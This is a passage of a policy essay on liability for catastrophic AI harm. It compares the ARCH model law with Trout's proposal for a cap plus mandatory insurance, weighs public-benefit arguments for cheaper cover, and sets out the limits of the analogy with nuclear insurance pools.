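In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published a model law for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The act would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which covers 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Illinois bill would have protected developers in disasters of about the same size.

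If several developers contributed to the model that caused the harm, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek the others' shares. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. It could not stop others from using the published model, so its main precautions would be testing before release and deciding whether to publish at all. That could prevent a disaster but also discourage useful open models.

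The ARCH Act would not make customers strictly liable, although victims could still sue them for negligence. It would also void contracts that require customers to pay the developer's liability under the Act. This would help the businesses that now accept developers' terms because they have few alternatives.

The ARCH Act has no cap and does not require insurance. A developer with $50 billion would therefore have no financial reason to keep a $50 billion accident from growing to $200 billion. Trout's insurance requirement would fill part of this gap, and a legislature could add it to the ARCH Act without adding his cap.

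### Do wide public benefits justify cheaper cover?

Trout also argues that AI developers' insurance premiums should be kept affordable because AI could benefit people who never pay the developer. For example, a model might help researchers discover a new drug. If the developer earned only a small part of the drug's benefit to patients worldwide, full liability could stop it from releasing the model even if the total benefit outweighed the risk.

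This argument applies only to benefits the developer cannot charge for. When a law firm pays for a model that saves it time, the developer's revenue already reflects part of that benefit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions using public money to underwrite private AI risk where the technology, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly provide a public good.

A cap is a poor way to pay for even a large public benefit, because it gives the most help to the most dangerous developer. Suppose two models bring the public the same benefit, and either could cause a $500 billion accident. With a $20 billion cap, the developer would not pay for the other $480 billion of harm. If the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000 for the first model and 1 in 1,000 for the second, this uncovered harm averages $48 million a year for the first and $480 million for the second. A research grant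 or a prize for a new drug could reward the benefit without reducing the developer's reason to take care.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A cap does less damage to safety when something else makes companies careful. Trout reports that the nuclear industry's insurance pool adds surcharges to premiums based on its engineers' inspections, and that the pool's ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's.

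AI insurers would find it harder to reward care. Trout accepts that they would probably base premiums on facts that are easy to check, such as the size of the developer and the industries that use its models. Such premiums would discourage a developer from expanding, but would not fall if it tested its models more thoroughly. Insurers could instead refuse cover to developers that lacked particular protections. Cyber insurers had the same power, but according to CSIS, the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that these insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently.

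Insurers also have trouble inspecting AI models. Developers restrict access to some of their most dangerous systems, which leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk," as a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS put it. Some insurers already rely on outside testing, and one AI insurer has its customers' systems checked every quarter. But that insurer covers at most $50 million per customer, so the arrangement hasn't been tried for catastrophic losses.

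A small number of developers could share losses in a pool, and each would bear a larger share than a reactor owner does. If five developers divided a $20 billion pool equally, the one that caused the accident would pay $4 billion, or 20%. The owner of a single reactor pays about 1% of the nuclear pool. But if a disaster caused AI stocks to collapse, all five developers could lose access to new money at once and be unable to pay. Electric utilities would be more likely to keep their income after an accident at another company's reactor, because their customers would still need power.

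The nuclear cap also came with a federal regulator that could refuse to license a reactor. Frontier AI has no such regulator. CSIS notes that Illinois and New York require outside audits of developers but do not license the auditors or attach legal consequences to their findings. The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verifiers, but it is still a bill. A cap passed before such rules take effect would weaken liability when little else requires developers to be careful.

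AI accidents may cross borders more easily than nuclear ones. A defect in a widely used model could harm people in dozens of countries within hours, and Tran points out that it is often unclear which country's courts and laws would apply. An American cap might not stop victims from suing abroad, so it would give developers and insurers less certainty than the nuclear cap does.

Nuclear and AI accidents differ most in how bad the worst loss could be. The federal government could pay for an accident as expensive as Fukushima, although the nuclear pool could not. It might also be able to pay for a $1 trillion AI accident, a loss nearly as large as the roughly $1.1 trillion that Trout reports American property and liability insurers hold to back all their policies. But some experts think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and nobody could pay compensation for that. Neither a cap nor unlimited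 liability would change what a developer paid after such a disaster, so governments that take the possibility seriously need safety rules that apply before a model can do the harm.
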